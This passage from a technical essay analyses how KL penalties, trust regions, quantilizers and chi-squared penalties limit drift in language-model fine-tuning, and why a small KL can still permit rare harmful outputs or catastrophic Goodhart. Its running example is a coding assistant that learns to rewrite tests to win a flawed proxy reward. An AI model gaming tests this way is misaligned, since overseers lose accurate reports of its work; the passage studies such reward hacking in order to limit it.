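TRPO's constraint uses the opposite order of KL from the penalty in language-model training, though the order makes no difference for small steps. Nachum and colleagues argue that the penalty's order suits objectives that also reward randomness in the policy, but point out that its quadratic form uses the Fisher matrix at the end of the step, which the algorithm doesn't know in advance. Their own method penalises divergence from a running average of the policy's past parameters, so the centre of the region lags behind the policy.

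The Fisher geometry also explains why limits on individual updates are a poor guide to total drift. To a first approximation, KL grows with the square of the distance moved, so the square root of KL behaves like a distance. Five equal steps in the same direction move the logits five times as far as one step and produce 25 times the KL, but the KLs of the five separate steps add up to only five times that of one step. For the same reason, the KLs recorded between reference resets add up to much less than the KL of the total drift.

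PPO's clipping doesn't account for curvature. Liu and colleagues tested whether this matters by training PPO on successive levels of Starpilot, a simple video game. PPO solved each level when trained on it alone, but its performance collapsed when it was trained on the levels in sequence, and widening the clipping bounds didn't help. Adding a KL or chi-squared penalty, both of which have the Fisher form for small policy changes, improved performance. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the directional information in these penalties. But the penalties also change how strongly the algorithm limits large policy changes, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

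They then argue that such penalties resist large changes too much, and replace them with one that levels off. For each sampled action, the new penalty is ½(1 − exp(−(ρ − 1)²)), where ρ is the ratio of new to old probability. Averaged over samples from the old policy, this reduces to ½ Var(δ) for small changes, so it has the same Fisher geometry as KL. But if the coding assistant came to rewrite the test every time, this penalty would be only 0.33, compared with about 3 nats for the KL in the language-model order and infinity for the order that TRPO limits. The penalty levels off so that a policy can leave an outdated strategy when a new one keeps earning high rewards. However, a successful reward hack also keeps earning high rewards, and penalties with the same local geometry can differ greatly in how strongly they resist it.

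### Rare answers barely register

Suppose the reference model gives some answer with probability one in a million, and training raises that answer's logit by 5. Its probability rises by a factor of about 148. The quadratic estimate of the KL divergence is ½ × 10⁻⁶ × 25, or 0.0000125 nats. The exact value is about 0.0006 nats, about 48 times as large.

If the logit of a rare answer with probability p changes by δ, the exact KL is close to p(δ · exp(δ) − exp(δ) + 1), while the quadratic estimate is pδ²/2. Their ratio depends only on δ. The estimate is about 7 per cent too low when δ is 0.1, half the true value when δ is 1, and far too low when δ is 5. The approximation therefore requires small changes in the logits, which a small total KL doesn't guarantee.

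This error makes the quadratic region much too large in the direction of rare answers. With a limit of 0.01 nats, the quadratic form allows the logit of the one-in-a-million answer to rise by about 141, but the exact KL reaches the limit at a rise of about 7.4.

Even with the error corrected, the KL divergence is small. Raising the probability of answer A from 0.70 to about 0.716, a change few users would notice, produces the same 0.0006 nats. Both the Fisher matrix and the exact KL weight changes by how often the answers occur, not by how much harm they do. If the rare answer deletes a user's files, a 148-fold increase in its probability matters far more than a slight increase in attempted repairs, but the penalty is the same for both.

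### Anchoring and the "implicit trust region"

Some recent work claims to obtain a trust region without an explicit limit or penalty. Wang (2025), in *ADPO*, proposes Anchored Direct Preference Optimization, which takes a small set of candidate answers to a prompt and gives each a score,

u(y) = ( log π(y) − log π₀(y) ) / τ,

where τ is a temperature that the developer chooses. A softmax over these scores gives an "anchored" distribution on the candidates. Training pulls this distribution toward a target q, which gives more probability to candidates with higher rewards, by minimising the KL from q to it.

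If q is proportional to exp(r/b), where b controls how sharply the target favours high rewards, the minimum satisfies

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( τr(y)/b )

on the candidates. This is the familiar KL-regularised optimum with β = b/τ. In the coding example, with all three answers as candidates and b and τ both equal to 1, training would end at the β = 1 policy, 0.252 nats from the reference. With τ = 0.2 it would end at the β = 5 policy, 0.0073 nats away. To that extent anchoring does keep the policy near the reference, and a smaller τ keeps it nearer.

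The trust-region claim concerns the shape of the loss near its minimum, where expanding the loss gives the Fisher form ½ Var(δ), but with the variance taken under q and δ measured from the minimum. Wang states that this quadratic bowl is centred on the target, not the anchor. The phrase "anchored trust region" can obscure this because it suggests that the policy is pulled back toward π₀.

At the reference, every score u is zero and the anchored distribution is uniform. The target in the example gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The loss at the reference is 0.27 nats above its minimum, so its gradient pushes the policy away from the reference. The target also determines the curvature. The diagonal entry for C, the rewritten test, is 0.223 under the target and 0.0475 under the reference. The curvature is therefore nearly five times as large along the answer with the highest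 proxy reward, and the loss penalises movement away from the amount of test-rewriting set by the flawed reward.

The temperature is another source of confusion. The curvature has a factor of 1/τ² in terms of the log-probabilities, but no factor of τ in terms of u, which already includes a division by τ. An early version of ADPO gives both forms correctly. Its successor, *APO* (Wang, 2025), replaces the KL with a wider family of divergences, but attaches the 1/τ² to u and so counts the temperature twice. At the paper's setting of τ = 0.8, the printed formula overstates the curvature in u by 56 per cent. The qualitative point that a smaller τ makes the loss steeper in log-probabilities still holds. *APO* also notes that its divergences all share the same local quadratic form up to a constant, so the choice among them matters mainly when the policy is far from the target.

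### What the candidates leave out

The anchored loss depends only on differences between the candidates' scores. If every candidate's log-probability falls by the same amount, the loss doesn't change, and the freed probability can go to any answer outside the set.

Suppose four candidates together have 40 per cent of the reference's probability, and training cuts each one's probability to a tenth. The other answers then share 96 per cent. If they keep their old proportions, the policy is 0.36 nats from the reference. If nearly all of that 96 per cent goes to a single answer that the reference gave once in a million, the policy is about 13 nats away. The loss on the four candidates is the same in both cases. DPO's loss also fails to distinguish between these cases if nobody compared the other answers.

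APO narrows the gap by sampling new candidates from the previous policy in each round, so an answer that becomes common will soon appear among them and receive a reward. This protection comes from the sampling and the reward, and has little to do with Fisher geometry. It doesn't cover answers too rare to appear in the samples, and it fails when the reward wrongly favours a common answer. APO also uses the previous policy as its anchor, so no fixed reference limits how far the policy drifts over many rounds.

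### What the tests of anchoring can show

DPO weighs each update relative to a reference, as Yuan, Yu and colleagues note in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*. ADPO's comparisons depend on an unusual description of DPO as a method with no anchor or, equivalently, a uniform reference. When it is certain which of two answers is better, ADPO's own loss for the pair reduces algebraically to the DPO loss. Gains over "standard DPO" in these tests therefore largely measure the value of having a reference, which real DPO already has.

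Yuan and colleagues also point to a drawback of using a reference model. When the reference gives the rejected answer a higher probability than the preferred one, DPO weakens its correction as soon as the policy does better than the reference, even if the policy is still wrong. For example, suppose the reference makes the rejected answer 14 times as likely as the preferred one. With β = 1, cutting that ratio to five reduces the strength of the correction by almost half, although the policy still favours the rejected answer.

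The early version of ADPO, from autumn 2025, tested small networks of about 8,000 to 260,000 parameters on artificial ranking problems, each with four candidates and a known best one. Wang corrupted the training signal in four ways: random noise with outliers, a shift between training and test data, deliberately flipped labels, and noise with very heavy tails. Each type of corruption had three levels of severity, making 12 settings, and each setting was run with ten random seeds. The anchored methods beat the unanchored baseline by 12 to 79 per cent, and versions that used all four candidates together did best in nine of the 12 settings.

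The score was the probability that the anchored distribution gave the best candidate, which differs from the probability that the policy would choose it. At the β = 1 optimum in the coding example, the anchored distribution gives answer C a probability of 0.67, while the policy gives it 0.21. The two probabilities are equal for a method with a uniform reference and τ = 1, so the comparison may have scored the anchored methods and the baseline on different quantities. The anchored methods also started with a reference that had been trained briefly on clean data. Wang reports that gains of 8 to 15 per cent remained with a random reference, which suggests that the clean data explain only part of the advantage.

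Another test compared a fixed anchor with one that periodically moved to the current policy. The moving anchor did 6 to 11 per cent better with outliers, flipped labels and heavy-tailed noise, and the fixed anchor did about 1 per cent better under the data shift. These figures measure how well the networks learned a ranking despite noise. The tests had no proxy reward with an exploitable flaw, which is where a fixed reference would help most.

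Results from simulated robots bear more directly on whether a small KL means similar behaviour. Wang trained small student networks to imitate a larger teacher. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the teacher scored about 8,477. A student with a slowly moving anchor came within 0.62 nats of the teacher, averaged over situations, but scored only 167. A student with a fixed anchor was 10.45 nats away and scored 279. The difference between the students' scores is within the spread across seeds, but both were less than 4 per cent of the teacher's score. Wang treats the low KL as support for the trust-region account, but here a small average divergence per action also went with a near-total loss of performance. This can happen in control tasks because small errors build up over an episode of many actions, much as per-token KL adds up over a long response.

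The January 2026 revision of ADPO moves to language models. Wang reports that the method beat GRPO, a common algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, by 30.9 per cent on reasoning tasks with Qwen3-1.7B. In *APO*, the same base model trained on school-competition mathematics gave comparable results with five algorithms, including an ADPO variant and GSPO, a refinement of GRPO. The size of any general advantage is therefore unclear. Both papers evaluate correct answers and training stability, which are reasonable tests of an optimiser but do not show whether a model near its reference remains safe.

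### Regions with different centres

The methods share one family of matrices but place the region in different places.

| Method | Centre of the region | When the centre moves | What the region leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty toward a reference | Reference policy | Only at a reference reset | Drift that earns enough reward |
| TRPO | Previous policy | After every update | Total drift over many updates |
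| ADPO | Training target | When the target or anchor changes | Answers outside the candidate set |

Training on human feedback often uses a KL penalty to keep the model close to the initial model and clipping to keep each update close to the current policy. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* argues that researchers have paid too little attention to the trade-off between the two.

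The trade-off has a simple solution if a second KL penalty stands in for clipping. Let β be the strength of the penalty toward the fixed reference and λ the strength of the penalty toward the previous policy πₜ. The best next policy is

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ π₀(y)^( β/(β+λ) ) · πₜ(y)^( λ/(β+λ) ) · exp( r(y)/(β+λ) ).

Each update moves the logits a fraction β/(β + λ) of the remaining distance to the optimum for β alone. A larger λ slows convergence but does not change that optimum.

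With β = 1 and λ = 4 in the coding example, the first update reaches the β = 5 optimum, 0.0073 nats from the reference. After ten updates the policy is 0.19 nats away and rewrites the test 19 per cent of the time, close to its final values of 0.25 nats and 21 per cent. With β = 0 and λ = 4, the policy is 1.6 nats from the reference after ten updates and rewrites the test 66 per cent of the time, and further updates raise that share.

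## What a limit on KL guarantees about rare harmful outputs

Limiting a policy's total KL from its reference also limits how common any kind of output can become, but this limit is loose for rare outputs. If the reference gives an answer once in a million times, a policy only 1 nat away can give it nearly one time in ten.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that a deployed model may answer billions of queries, so even a one-in-a-million failure is a large risk. Such a failure would happen about a thousand times in a billion queries.

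### The least KL that an event needs

Take any set of outputs, such as every answer that deletes a user's files, and call it H. The reference produces an output in H with probability ε, and the trained policy does so with probability p. Splitting the KL sum into outputs inside and outside H gives

KL(π ‖ π₀) = p log(p/ε) + (1 − p) log[ (1 − p)/(1 − ε) ] + p · K₁ + (1 − p) · K₂.

K₁ is the KL between the two policies' relative probabilities inside H, and K₂ is the same for the outputs outside it. Neither can be negative, so

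KL(π ‖ π₀) ≥ p log(p/ε) + (1 − p) log[ (1 − p)/(1 − ε) ].

Merging outcomes never increases the divergence between two distributions, and this bound is a case of that rule, the data-processing inequality. A policy reaches the bound exactly when it multiplies the reference probability of every output in H by one factor and that of every other output by another. Solving for p gives the highest rate of harm that each KL limit allows.

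| KL limit (nats) | Ceiling if the reference rate is one in a million | Ceiling if it is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.68% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 76% | 52% |
| KL needed for certainty | 13.8 | 20.7 |

The ceiling on a harmful output's probability depends on the logarithm of its probability under the reference model, so a much safer reference lowers the ceiling only a little. At a limit of 1 nat, making the reference a thousand times safer lowers the ceiling only from 9.5 to 5.9 per cent. To guarantee that a one-in-a-million output doesn't double in frequency, the KL limit would have to be about 0.0000004 nats.

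Most policies within the KL limit produce harmful outputs far less often than the limit allows. Training pushes the policy towards the maximum rate when the proxy reward favours the harmful outputs. If they all earn a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, the KL-regularised optimum multiplies the probability of each harmful output by the same factor, which makes harmful outputs as common as they can be at that KL from the reference. With β at about 0.086, the optimum is 1 nat from the reference and produces harmful outputs 9.5 per cent of the time.

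If training reaches the optimum, knowing β and the range of the rewards can give a stronger guarantee. With rewards between 0 and 1, training can multiply an output's probability by at most exp(1/β). At β = 1, this keeps a one-in-a-million output below three in a million, but at β = 0.02 it rules out nothing.

Ordinary reinforcement learning also does little to remove harmful outputs that are already rare. Zhao and colleagues explain that it directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model happens to produce that output during training. They tested this with DistilGPT2, a small language model, on one prompt with two-token answers, so they could calculate the total probability of offensive answers exactly. Standard methods reduced this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. Their method, which trains a second model to find low-reward answers and lowers the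 probability of those too, made offensive answers much less likely at nearly the same average reward. However, it can only find harmful answers that the reward function gives low scores.

### Averages over tokens and prompts

At an average of 0.01 nats per token, a 1,000-token response has a sequence KL of 10 nats, enough to raise the probability of a one-in-a-million kind of response to 76 per cent. The divergence can all fall on one token. Suppose the reference starts one response in 22,026 (e¹⁰) with a token that leads into harmful instructions. A policy that always starts with that token, and then follows the reference exactly, has a sequence KL of 10 nats, so its average over 1,000 tokens is still 0.01.

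In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) saw something similar in a trained model. Their agent, built on the language model Mixtral, played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies had positive sentiment. They fixed its total KL for the conversation at 10 or 20 nats. The agent used much of this total early on to switch to empty replies, and continuing to give them added very little KL. Lengthening the conversation with the same total lowered the KL per token, but empty replies stayed about as frequent at 10 nats and became more frequent at 20. They advise developers to think in terms of total KL.

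Averaging over prompts hides damage in the same way. If one prompt in 1,000 carries 10 nats and the rest carry none, the mean is 0.01 nats. With a reference rate of one in a million, at most about 0.08 per cent of all responses are harmful, which is within the table's 0.16 per cent ceiling for 0.01 nats. But someone who sends the affected prompt could get a harmful answer three times in four. If that prompt becomes more common, rising from one in 1,000 during training to one in ten after release, the overall rate can reach 7.6 per cent without any further change to the model.

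Prompts absent from training have no weight in the average, so even the tightest limit doesn't cover them.

### Pinsker's inequality

The best-known way to turn a KL figure into a statement about behaviour is Pinsker's inequality. For every event,

| p − ε | ≤ √( KL/2 ).

The largest such difference over all events is the total variation distance between the two policies. When the KL divergence is 2 nats, the right-hand side reaches 1 and the inequality no longer restricts the difference, since two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

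Pinsker's inequality is loose for rare events even when the KL is small. At 0.01 nats it allows a rise of 7 percentage points, and at 1 nat a rise of 71, but the exact ceilings for a one-in-a-million event are 0.16 and 9.5 per cent. The proof shows why. It holds the event's probability under the trained model, p, fixed and moves its probability under the reference, q, away from p. The two-outcome KL and 2(q − p)² are both zero when q equals p. As q moves, the KL changes at the rate (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), and 2(q − p)² changes at the rate 4(q − p). Since q(1 − q) is never more than a quarter, the KL grows at least as fast, which proves the inequality. The two rates are equal when q is one half, but when q is one in a million the KL changes 250,000 times as fast as 2(q − p)², so the bound is loose there.

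Pinsker's inequality is therefore more useful for common outcomes, or for the average of a quality score between 0 and 1, which also can't shift by more than √(KL/2).

### What the limit does secure

Any finite KL limit prevents the policy from producing outputs that have zero probability under the reference model. Softmax gives every output a nonzero probability, so this helps only where something else excludes an output, such as a filter that blocks certain tokens in the reference model.

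Raising an output to a given probability also takes more KL when the output is rarer under the reference model, which isn't true of some other measures. The next table gives the minimum value of each measure that a policy needs to raise an event's probability to 10 per cent. The units differ between rows, so comparisons are useful only within a row.

| Measure of change | From one in a thousand | From one in a million | From one in a billion |
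|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| KL from reference to policy | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| KL from policy to reference (the usual penalty) | 0.37 | 1.06 | 1.75 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 9.8 | 10,000 | 10 million |
| Largest probability ratio | 100 | 100,000 | 100 million |

A total variation limit allows the same increase in probability for a rare output as for a common one. Cohen and colleagues prove that when an agent maximises reward under such a limit, only the actions with the highest expected reward gain probability. With a limit of 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the coding assistant would move ten percentage points of probability from attempted repairs to rewritten tests. Cohen and colleagues consider KL the better choice for safety, although their main result is that it too can fail when the reference is a model trained to imitate people.

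All the measures in the table except the last are f-divergences. Each averages some function f of the probability ratio π/π₀ under the reference, and the growth of f at large ratios determines how much a rare output costs. For the usual KL, f(x) is x log x, which grows only a little faster than x. For chi-squared it is (x − 1)². Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, give the optimal policy for a large class of these penalties:

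π\*(y) = π₀(y) · g( (r(y) − λ)/β ),

where g is the inverse of the derivative of f, and λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. With the usual KL, g is an exponential, while a chi-squared term makes g grow roughly in a straight line.

### Capping the probability ratio

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer directly limits the ratio of each output's probability to its probability under the reference model. It ranks the reference's possible outputs by proxy reward, keeps the top outputs that together hold a share q of the reference's probability, and samples from them in proportion to their reference probabilities. The ratio therefore cannot exceed 1/q for any output.

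For any cost c(y) that is never negative, the average under the new policy, Σ π(y) c(y), is therefore at most (1/q) Σ π₀(y) c(y). *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a 0.1-quantilizer, whose expected cost is at most ten times that of its reference. The bound holds even if nobody knows what the cost function is or that a particular harm exists.

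A 0.1-quantilizer has a KL divergence of at most log 10, or 2.3 nats, from its reference. If the reference gives a particular answer one time in a million, the quantilizer can give it at most ten times in a million, but another policy within the same KL limit can give it 20 per cent of the time.

No weaker limit provides the same guarantee. If a policy makes some output more than 1/q times as likely as the reference does, and only that output is harmful, the policy's expected harm exceeds the bound. Among policies within the cap, the quantilizer gets the most proxy reward because it gives the highest-scoring outputs as much probability as the cap allows.

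The cap has to apply to whole responses, because a cap of 1.01 on each token's ratio would allow a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens. The same compounding occurs over a long series of linked decisions when a disaster requires many slightly unusual steps.

A quantilizer's safety also depends on its reference. If the reference already has a high expected cost, the quantilizer's can be up to ten times as high, and it can reach that limit when the harmful outputs are the ones with the highest proxy reward. *When to use quantilization* adds that the task must be one where performing somewhat better than a human is enough.

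Drawing many samples from the reference model and picking at random from the best tenth approximates a 0.1-quantilizer. Taking the best of N samples gives a similar guarantee, because an output can't be chosen unless it is drawn, and the chance of drawing it is at most N times its reference probability. Both methods need extra computation for every answer. It is less clear how to train a model to behave like a quantilizer, and a comment on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, calls this an open problem.

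A tight cap also rules out the amount of drift some developers have wanted. The higher of Ziegler and colleagues' KL targets was 10 nats. A policy at that target must make some outputs at least 22,026 times as likely as they are under the reference model, and a cap loose enough to allow this would let the probability of a one-in-a-million harm rise to 2.2 per cent.

### Chi-squared penalties

The chi-squared divergence equals the average of π/π₀ under the trained policy, minus 1. KL is the average of the natural logarithm of the same ratio, also under the trained policy. If training makes an output 1,000 times as likely as it was under the reference, each occurrence counts as about 7 in the KL average and about 1,000 in the chi-squared average.

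Its guarantee comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which gives

E[ c ] ≤ √( (1 + χ²) · E₀[ c² ] ),

where E is the average under the trained policy and E₀ the average under the reference. For a one-in-a-million event, a chi-squared divergence of 1 caps the probability at about 0.1 per cent. The bound depends on the average squared cost under the reference, so it is weaker than a quantilizer's for very rare and very costly disasters.

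*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) applies the same inequality to a reward model's errors. The reward model is trained on people's comparisons of answers sampled from the reference, so its scores are accurate for typical reference answers. The chi-squared divergence then limits how much larger the errors can be on a new policy's answers.

Their method, χPO, implements this with a one-line change to DPO that adds the ratio π/π₀ to its logarithm. This is equivalent to penalising chi-squared and KL divergence together. They keep the KL term because a chi-squared penalty alone can reduce an answer's probability to exactly zero, where the formula linking rewards to probabilities no longer holds. If rewards run from 0 to R, the optimal policy under the mixed penalty multiplies an answer's probability by at most about 1 + R/β, whereas KL alone allows exp(R/β).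 Suppose a one-in-a-million harmful answer has reward 1, every other answer has reward 0, and β = 0.1. The optimal policy gives the harmful answer 2.2 per cent of the time under KL alone and about nine times in a million under the mixed penalty.

The theorem bounds how far the trained policy's true reward can fall below that of any other policy. "True reward" here means whatever the people comparing answers prefer. Given n human comparisons and a suitable β, the shortfall is at most proportional to √(C/n), where C is 1 plus the other policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference. For methods such as DPO, the corresponding guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent. The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the network can represent the optimum, and the bound's constant grows exponentially with the range of rewards.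 The guarantee covers mistakes that come from having too few comparisons, but not harms that the people comparing answers overlook.

One of their examples has four answers. A sound default has reference probability 1/2 and reward 1/2. Two rare answers each have probability 1/(2n), and one is excellent (reward 1) while the other is worthless (reward 0). The fourth answer is common and worthless. The comparisons may well include neither rare answer, and the reward model can then easily swap their rewards. With n = 1,000 and β = 0.07, the KL optimum for the mistaken reward gives the worthless rare answer 56 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent under the mixed penalty. Raising β to 0.15 brings the KL figure below 3 per cent, so the failure here depends partly on tuning. But Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to show that DPO can fail at every β.

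Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a different assumption, that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation ρ over the reference's own behaviour. Measuring both gains in standard deviations under the reference, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · ( proxy gain − √( (1 − ρ²) · χ² ) ).

In the opening example, the coding assistant's proxy rewards for repairing, asking and rewriting averaged 0.8, 0 and 1. The true rewards are 0.8, 0 and 0, which gives a correlation of 0.82. Training changed the probabilities of the three actions from (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) to (0.70, 0.10, 0.20), a chi-squared divergence of 0.54. The proxy gain and the deduction are both 0.42 standard deviations, so the theorem guarantees only that the true reward has not fallen, and it was in fact unchanged. For a policy that always rewrites the test, the theorem allows a loss of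 up to 1.7 standard deviations, and the actual loss is 1.5.

Using the theorem as a safety check requires estimating the correlation, and rare, very harmful outputs can make the estimate wrong. An output that occurs once in a million and has a true reward of −1,000 adds about 1 to the variance of the true reward, yet a sample of 10,000 outputs would miss it 99 times in 100. Laidlaw and colleagues also note that their theorem does not guarantee that any policy will increase the true reward.

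### The price in lost reward

The next table compares the three kinds of limit for the coding assistant with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Each limit is set so that the best policy is 0.192 nats from the reference.

| Limit | A: repair | B: ask | C: rewrite test | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.74 |
| Ratio of at most 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

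The cap nearly halves the rate of rewritten tests compared with the KL penalty and lowers proxy reward by 0.05. That trade is worthwhile here because the proxy is wrong. If answer C were an excellent but unusual repair, the same cap would suppress it just as much.

The main drawback of the stronger limits is that they also restrict rare useful outputs. Suppose the reference solves a hard problem once in a million attempts. A KL penalty with a small β can make the solution routine, but a cap of 10 on the probability ratio allows it at most ten times in a million. In Huang and colleagues' analysis, this drawback appears as a bias of up to β times C. For a policy that always gives the one-in-a-million solution, C is a million, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing about matching that policy.

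In experiments, χPO's stronger penalty helped mainly when training went too far. The task was summarising Reddit posts with a one-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. At β = 0.05, after one pass through the data, χPO won 56.5 per cent of comparisons and DPO won 55.8, a difference within the noise. After four passes, χPO won 48.0 per cent and DPO 38.0. At β = 0.005, after one pass, χPO won 50.6 per cent and DPO 14.7. At equal β, χPO also stayed much closer to the reference in KL, so some of its advantage comes from penalising drift more. The two methods' best scores were almost the same.

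Laidlaw and colleagues found a similarly small difference when they trained a language model on a weak reward model and used a stronger one as the true reward. With each penalty at its best setting, the median true reward was 16.9 for chi-squared and 16.8 for KL. It was 16.4 for the reference model and 9.2 for training with no penalty.

In their simulation of insulin dosing, the choice of what to penalise mattered much more than the choice of divergence. Penalties on changes to each dose, averaged over time, did no better than the reference with either divergence. A slightly lower dose at every step is a small change by that measure, but it can push a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalties on changes to the whole pattern of glucose levels and doses cut the shortfall in true reward by about a third with either divergence. The two kinds of penalty are the same for a chatbot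 that gives a single response, but they differ for an agent that acts over many steps.

Wu and colleagues find that, in theory, mixing chi-squared with KL has an advantage over KL alone in learning speed. In their setting, a model chooses answers, receives human comparisons and updates over T rounds. Its accumulated shortfall grows only with log T for every penalty they cover, but a constant in the result depends on the penalty. This constant is 1 for KL, smaller for the mixed penalty, and at least 1 for KL in the reverse order. In simulations with ten possible actions, the model also learned faster with the mixed penalty than with KL. But they measure the shortfall against the best policy for each penalty's own objective, so a smaller constant means the model reaches its target sooner, whether or not that target is safe.

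## Two proofs that a small KL can accompany a bad policy

Developers who find a small KL reassuring assume that the reward is roughly accurate near the reference and that the reference itself behaves acceptably. Two proofs from 2024 each show what can happen when one of these assumptions fails. One shows that a policy can get a huge reward while hardly moving from the reference if the reward has rare but enormous errors. The other shows that when the reference is a learned imitation of trusted people, a policy can stay close to it and still do things those people would never do.

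### Rewards with heavy tails

The proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the true utility, meaning what the designers want, and X is the error. How well a KL penalty guards against the error depends on the tail of the reward, which is the probability that an output sampled from the reference scores above a high level t. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, this probability shrinks at least as fast as some exponential function of t. In a heavy-tailed distribution, it shrinks more slowly than every exponential. For example, if the chance of exceeding t is 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed, one output in 8,000 scores above 20, compared with about two in a billion if the chance is e⁻ᵗ, which is light-tailed.

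Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a heavy-tailed reward allows policies with an average reward as high as one likes and a KL as small as one likes. They pick a high level t and a constant c. The new policy gives the outputs that score above t a combined probability of c/t, multiplying each one's reference probability by the same factor, and scales everything else down evenly. Each of these outputs scores more than t, so together they add at least about c/t × t = c to the average reward. If the reference gave them a combined probability of q, the KL is at most

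(c/t) · log[ (c/t)/q ].

Raising t shrinks the first factor and increases the logarithm. With a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the KL falls toward zero. With the exponential tail, log(1/q) equals t and the KL settles at about c. The table uses c = 10.

| Level t | Combined probability of outputs above t | KL if the tail is 1/t³ | KL if the tail is e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
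| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |
| 10 million | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 10.0 |

In every row, the average reward rises by about 15 with the heavy tail and by about 10 with the light one. A larger c would give a larger rise, and with the heavy tail a high enough t would still bring the KL close to zero. The construction works for language models because suitable probabilities for each token can produce any distribution over whole texts.

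True utility hardly changes. If V is light-tailed, a KL near zero keeps the average of V close to its value under the reference, so the policy with the very high reward is no better than the untrained model. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Despite the name, the result is only that optimisation achieves nothing. Rare outputs can still cause harm. In the table's first row, texts that the reference produces one time in a billion make up 1 per cent of what the policy writes.

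The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. With a heavy-tailed reward, Z in the formula for the optimal policy is infinite at every β, so the penalised objective has no maximum and the result depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL would both keep growing, in which case utility could grow too.

Kwa and colleagues are more pessimistic about a fixed cap on KL, or a controller that steers toward a target KL. With a cap of 1 nat and the 1/t³ tail, a policy that uses the whole cap to make outputs scoring above 1,000 more likely produces them 5.9 per cent of the time and gains almost 90 units of reward. Using half the cap for better answers instead would give up more than 40 of those units, and better answers are unlikely to add that much reward. They therefore expect utility to end up near the reference's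 level, though they support this with a toy model and don't prove it.

### Why independence matters

The same paper has an encouraging theorem for the case where V and X are light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit. The KL-regularised optimum then reaches arbitrarily high utility as β falls toward zero.

A case with normal distributions shows why. Suppose that under the reference V and X have standard deviations of 1 and 2. The optimum multiplies each output's probability by exp((V + X)/β), which is exp(V/β) times exp(X/β). Because V and X are independent, the factor for X does not affect the distribution of V, and utility rises exactly as it would under a perfect reward. At β = 0.5 the average of V rises by 2 and the average of X by 8. The total KL is 10 nats, of which 8 come from the error and do not raise utility.

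Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate it. They also show that a natural way to weaken it fails. Let V follow a standard normal distribution. When V is between −1 and 1, let X be a normal error with mean zero and variance 4, and otherwise let X be zero. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility. But the highest rewards now come almost entirely from the middle band, where errors occur, so selecting for extreme reward never pushes average utility above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0. It is in fact 1, the top of the band, but the conclusion that utility stops rising still holds.)

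Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, study two cases without assuming that the goal and the error are independent. They model optimisation without a KL term, by keeping only outcomes whose proxy exceeds a rising threshold. When the goal and the error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising however the two are correlated. In their heavy-tailed case, large errors tend to occur where the goal is low, and optimising the proxy drives the goal to its minimum, so heavy tails combined with this kind of dependence can reduce utility rather than leave it unchanged.

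### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested whether existing reward models have heavy-tailed scores. The reward model Starling 7B-alpha gave roughly normal scores to 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. A smaller reward model, based on Pythia 1.4B, also looked light-tailed on strings of random tokens, but Starling's scores on 30,000 such strings were ambiguous.

They then searched for high-scoring strings with a method that others had developed for attacking chatbots. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and Llama would write it with a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that produced this string 1 per cent of the time would be 13 nats from Llama and would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, which is far less per nat than the policies in the table gain.

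These results make catastrophic Goodhart unlikely for those models on ordinary text, but they can't rule it out. A sample of 16,000 is too small to reveal much about outputs that occur once in a billion samples, and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings. The tests also measured the reward rather than its error, although a light-tailed reward usually implies a light-tailed error.

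A later experiment suggests that tests on ordinary text may miss heavy-tailed rewards. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. But when they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a KL penalty to exploit weaknesses in a larger reward model, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. Scores from a separate reward model rose at first and then fell. The experiment doesn't confirm the assumption in Kwa and colleagues' theorem, which concerns rewards under the reference, because these rewards came from the trained policy. But it shows that a policy under KL regularisation can find unusually high rewards that sampling from the reference would probably miss.

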